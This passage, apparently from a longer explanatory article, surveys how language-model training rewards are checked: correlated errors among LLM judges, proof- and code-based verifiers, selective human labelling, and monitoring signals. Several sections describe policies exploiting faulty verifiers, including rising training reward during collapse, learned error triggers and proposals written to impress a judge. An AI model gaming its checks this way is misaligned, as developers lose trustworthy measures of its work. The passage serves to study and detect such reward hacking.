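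Suppose the three pairs of annotators agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so e₁ is 0.8 and the first annotator is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate. This calculation requires no known right answers, but accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would give the same agreement rates. As with the inverted equaliser, some outside knowledge is needed to rule out the reversed solution.

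The method fails when annotators share errors. Suppose two annotators are 70% accurate and always give the same answer, while a third is independent and 90% accurate. Each of the first two agrees with the third on 66% of items. The formula then gives estimated accuracies of 100% for the first two and 66% for the third.

### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much language models share errors when acting as judges. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the label chosen most often by 100 people.

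The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is approximately

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found a φ of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. If the false positives of the two filters in the opening example had this correlation, about 10% of wrong items would pass both, compared with 4% under independence.

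The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain vote, though it helped a little on one of the other datasets.

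Using models from different developers did not solve the problem, since the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. Some items were hard for everyone, but that explained only 7 to 14% of the shortfall. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been defensible. But even on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

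These judges are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result with ten open-weight models, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Retraining a filter with a new seed therefore provides a less independent check than using another model, and neither is close to fully independent.

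### A proof before the reward

A formal proof is a stronger check than another opinion. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, added one to majority voting, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the most common one becomes the candidate.
2. Other models translate the problem and the candidate into a formal statement, check the translation and search for a proof.
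3. If they find a proof, answers that match the candidate get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.
4. If they find none, the candidate gets a reward near zero. Among the remaining answers, the more common ones gain and the rarer ones lose.

For example, suppose four answers are A, three are B and one is C, and there is no proof of A. The rewards are then about −0.003 for A, +0.086 for B and −0.25 for C.

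The table gives average scores on nine tests. The first four rows differ only in the reward that answers receive when there is no proof.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, otherwise step 4 | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof, otherwise none | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, otherwise random | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Proof, otherwise the majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
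| Majority answer, no proofs | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

With all three models, the full method either beat training on true answers or came within 0.4 points of it. For the two smaller models, most or all of the gain over majority voting came from step 4, where the only outside information is that no proof was found.

If the majority answer gets a reward of 1 with or without a proof, the fourth and fifth rows describe the same reward. Yet their scores differ by up to 7.3 points. Chance or some undescribed difference between the runs must have caused this gap, and either could also affect the close match between the first and last rows.

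The proof check also makes mistakes. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, because a valid proof can establish a statement that mistranslates the problem. It accepted 88.0% of right answers, but only about 30% with a single attempt at each proof. The trained policy was about equally accurate in both cases, so missed proofs did little harm here, as long as accepted answers were usually right.

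For Qwen2.5-7B, the system proved the candidate answer on 53% of problems at the start and on 71% after 400 steps, so the checking was not especially sparse either. The system limited the checking by testing only the most common of the eight answers to each problem. Testing the second and third most common answers too brought almost no benefit, because when the most common answer was wrong, usually none of the eight was right.

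### Which answers to buy

Many problems have no formal proof, but a person can be paid to supply the answer. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained true answers for 20% of the problems in each batch and compared ways to choose those problems. For the rest, most of the methods used the majority vote. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3.

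| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| Majority votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| 20% true answers, random problems | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20% true answers, ideal choice of problems | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| 20% true answers, CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| True answers only | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Labeling randomly chosen problems gave no consistent benefit, and training still collapsed. This may be because random selection leaves the error rate among the remaining pseudo-labels about the same. If the majority answer is wrong on 400 of 1,000 problems, correct labels for 200 random problems fix about 80 of those mistakes. The other 800 problems still have 320 wrong pseudo-labels, or 40%. Using all 200 labels on problems with wrong majority answers would lower this to 25%.

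Correct labels are most valuable for problems the policy can solve but where the right answer loses the vote. Wang and colleagues score each problem by the distance between the advantages that GRPO would calculate from the true answer and from the majority answer. If five of eight answers agree on a mistake and the other three are right, the majority label reverses the sign of every advantage, and the score is 5.7. If none of the eight is right, the true answer would produce no update, and the score is 2.8. If the majority is right, the score is zero.

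The "ideal choice" in the table uses this score, which requires the true answers in advance. CARE, the practical method, predicts the score with small classifiers trained on the labels it has already bought. The classifiers use the policy's hidden states, the lengths of its answers and the spread of the vote. CARE keeps the majority label where it looks most reliable, buys answers where the predicted score is highest and drops the remaining problems.

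CARE beat even the ideal choice of problems to label, so label placement cannot fully explain its advantage. For the smallest model, ideal placement did no better than majority votes alone. CARE also drops doubtful problems. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues found that every method other than CARE worked better when they trained only on the outside answers, without the majority-vote labels. Labels on randomly chosen problems were useful, but the wrong majority-vote labels did enough damage to hide the benefit.

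### A poor verifier that still helps

A check can also be easy to run but unreliable. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model turn each answer's reasoning into a short Python program, run it and compare the result with the answer. In their main setting, an answer that passed counted as five votes and any other answer as one. The policy then trained on the answer with the most votes, as in ordinary majority voting.

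Only 25 to 39% of the answers that passed were right, but few answers were right to begin with. For one policy, the published figures imply that about 13 of every 100 answers were right, and that the verifier passed 7 of those and 20 of the 87 wrong ones. An answer that passed was therefore nearly twice as likely to be right as the average answer. Across three policies, J was between about 0.24 and 0.36.

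The weighted vote beat the ordinary vote in all 15 combinations of model and test. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8%, compared with 18.3% when the same verifier did not run code. Two of the three policies kept most of the gain when the policy's own model wrote the checking programs, so the benefit did not depend on a more knowledgeable verifier.

Counting only the answers that passed was less reliable than the weighted vote. Suppose 20 of 64 answers are right, but the verifier cannot turn their reasoning into working code and rejects them all, while one wrong answer passes. If only passing answers count, the wrong answer becomes the label. In the weighted vote, the wrong answer gets 5 votes and the right answer gets 20. With weighting, a weak verifier can therefore decide a close vote but not overturn a clear one.

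The weighting cannot make up for a verifier that is bad enough. With a very small coding model, the labels became less stable than those from a plain vote.

### Trusted checks between faulty ones

Egashira and colleagues instead spread their checking over time. They trained policies with the faulty arithmetic verifiers described earlier but used an exact verifier at regular intervals. Where the faulty verifier alone had stalled learning, an exact check every 10 steps was enough to reduce the stall to a delay. Where it had caused collapse, an exact check every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required a check every 2 steps.

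The difference comes from what the model learns on the steps checked by the faulty verifier. In a stall, it learns nothing from them, so all its progress comes from the steps checked by an exact verifier, at about a tenth of the speed. In a collapse, it learns the wrong method from them, and the exactly checked steps have to outweigh that training.

A rough calculation gives the break-even point. If a share s of steps has a J of 1 and the rest have a negative J, the average is positive when

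s > |J| / (1 + |J|).

An exact check every 10 steps is enough only if the faulty verifier's J is above about −0.11. At −0.5, one step in three has to be exact, and even at −1, making more than half the steps exact is enough. The calculation treats all steps as equally strong and J as fixed. Neither is true in practice, but the result agrees with the pattern Egashira and colleagues found.

The amount of checking needed depends on what training does with the unchecked items, which helps to explain why a fifth of the labels was enough for CARE but not for random labelling. CARE drops most of the doubtful items and JURY-RL withholds the reward from an unproved majority, so their checks have few errors to counteract. With random labelling, the model still trains on every wrong majority that goes unchecked, just as the alternating runs still train on the faulty verifier's verdicts.

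### What to measure

A developer can't know in advance how much checking a loop will need, so they have to watch for signs that it needs more. Gupta and Joshi recommend estimating the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. More frequent estimates would be safer, since a policy can find an exploitable error within a few dozen steps.

Measuring J, the verifier's acceptance rate for right outputs minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, requires an outside check on a sample of current outputs. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, a measured J of 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.12. That is enough to show that the verifier still works, but not to detect a J slightly below zero. A verifier that accepts 80% of right outputs and 85% of wrong ones has a J of −0.05, and distinguishing that from zero takes about 440 outputs of each kind.

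The sample should be random and stay out of training. Labels chosen by a method such as CARE are good for training but misleading as a measurement, because they come mostly from problems where the majority is likely to be wrong. If the filter trains on the sample, its errors there will shrink faster than its errors elsewhere.

J describes only the current verdicts and doesn't show which error the policy will discover next, so the developer also needs to plot true reward beside training reward. Gupta and Joshi report a run with majority voting in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. On a plot of training reward alone, the run would have looked successful.

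Developers who track only true reward can also miss a problem. In most of Egashira and colleagues' alternating runs, accuracy improved, but the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1. The policies had learned to combine the error's trigger with correct reasoning. A developer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the verifier was sound and stop the exact checks, and learning would then stall.

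Average accuracy can hide problems that the policy no longer solves, so it helps to count these separately. Some problems will appear lost by chance, even if the policy hasn't changed. For example, a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all of 16 attempts. Testing the original policy twice shows how many apparent losses to expect from chance alone.

If J falls towards zero or the two rewards diverge, the developer can stop, collect fresh labels for the filter and restart the policy from an earlier version. Continuing to train in the hope of recovery makes sense only if J is still positive.

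### Tasks with no cheap outside check

All these measurements assume that someone can check which outputs are right, which is often easier than producing them. He et al. found early signs that rewards based on such checks can keep improving a model without the usual collapse. They also describe methods that use existing text as the check, for example by rewarding a model for predicting how a document continues. Neither approach helps much with questions whose answers may take years to emerge, such as which of two research projects is more worthwhile.

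Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE* (2026), using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time (J = 0.2), compared with an estimated 77% for humans (J = 0.54). With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Greater general ability has not obviously helped. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

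Learned judges may still be worth using here. Expert time is scarce, and expert labels are noisy too because experts disagree. Liao and colleagues' verifier was also weak, with a J not much above 0.2, but it improved training when combined with other evidence. If a judge's errors were random, averaging over many proposals would eventually recover a useful signal.

The judges' errors are unlikely to be independent. Thirteen independent judges who were each right 60% of the time would reach 77% by majority vote. But if their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's panel, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones, and even three independent judges would reach only 65%. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for research proposals, but it is probably not much lower for a question this vague.

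Presentation is also a likely route for a policy to exploit its judge. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare AI-written research proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. A judge can assess presentation from the text alone, but success depends on facts that the text may not contain. The policy could therefore learn to write more impressive proposals for research that is no more likely to work. The experts also predicted success rather than observing it, so training on their labels would pass on whatever errors they share.

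Current evidence supports using learned judges to decide which proposals experts should read first, but weighs against using them as the main reward for a policy. Sorting proposals creates little pressure to exploit the judge's errors, because no policy trains on its verdicts. Experts should also read some proposals chosen at random, including ones the judge ranked low, because otherwise nobody would discover which good ideas it rejects. As projects finish, their results can provide a slow outside check on both the judge and the experts, but only for projects that were funded.
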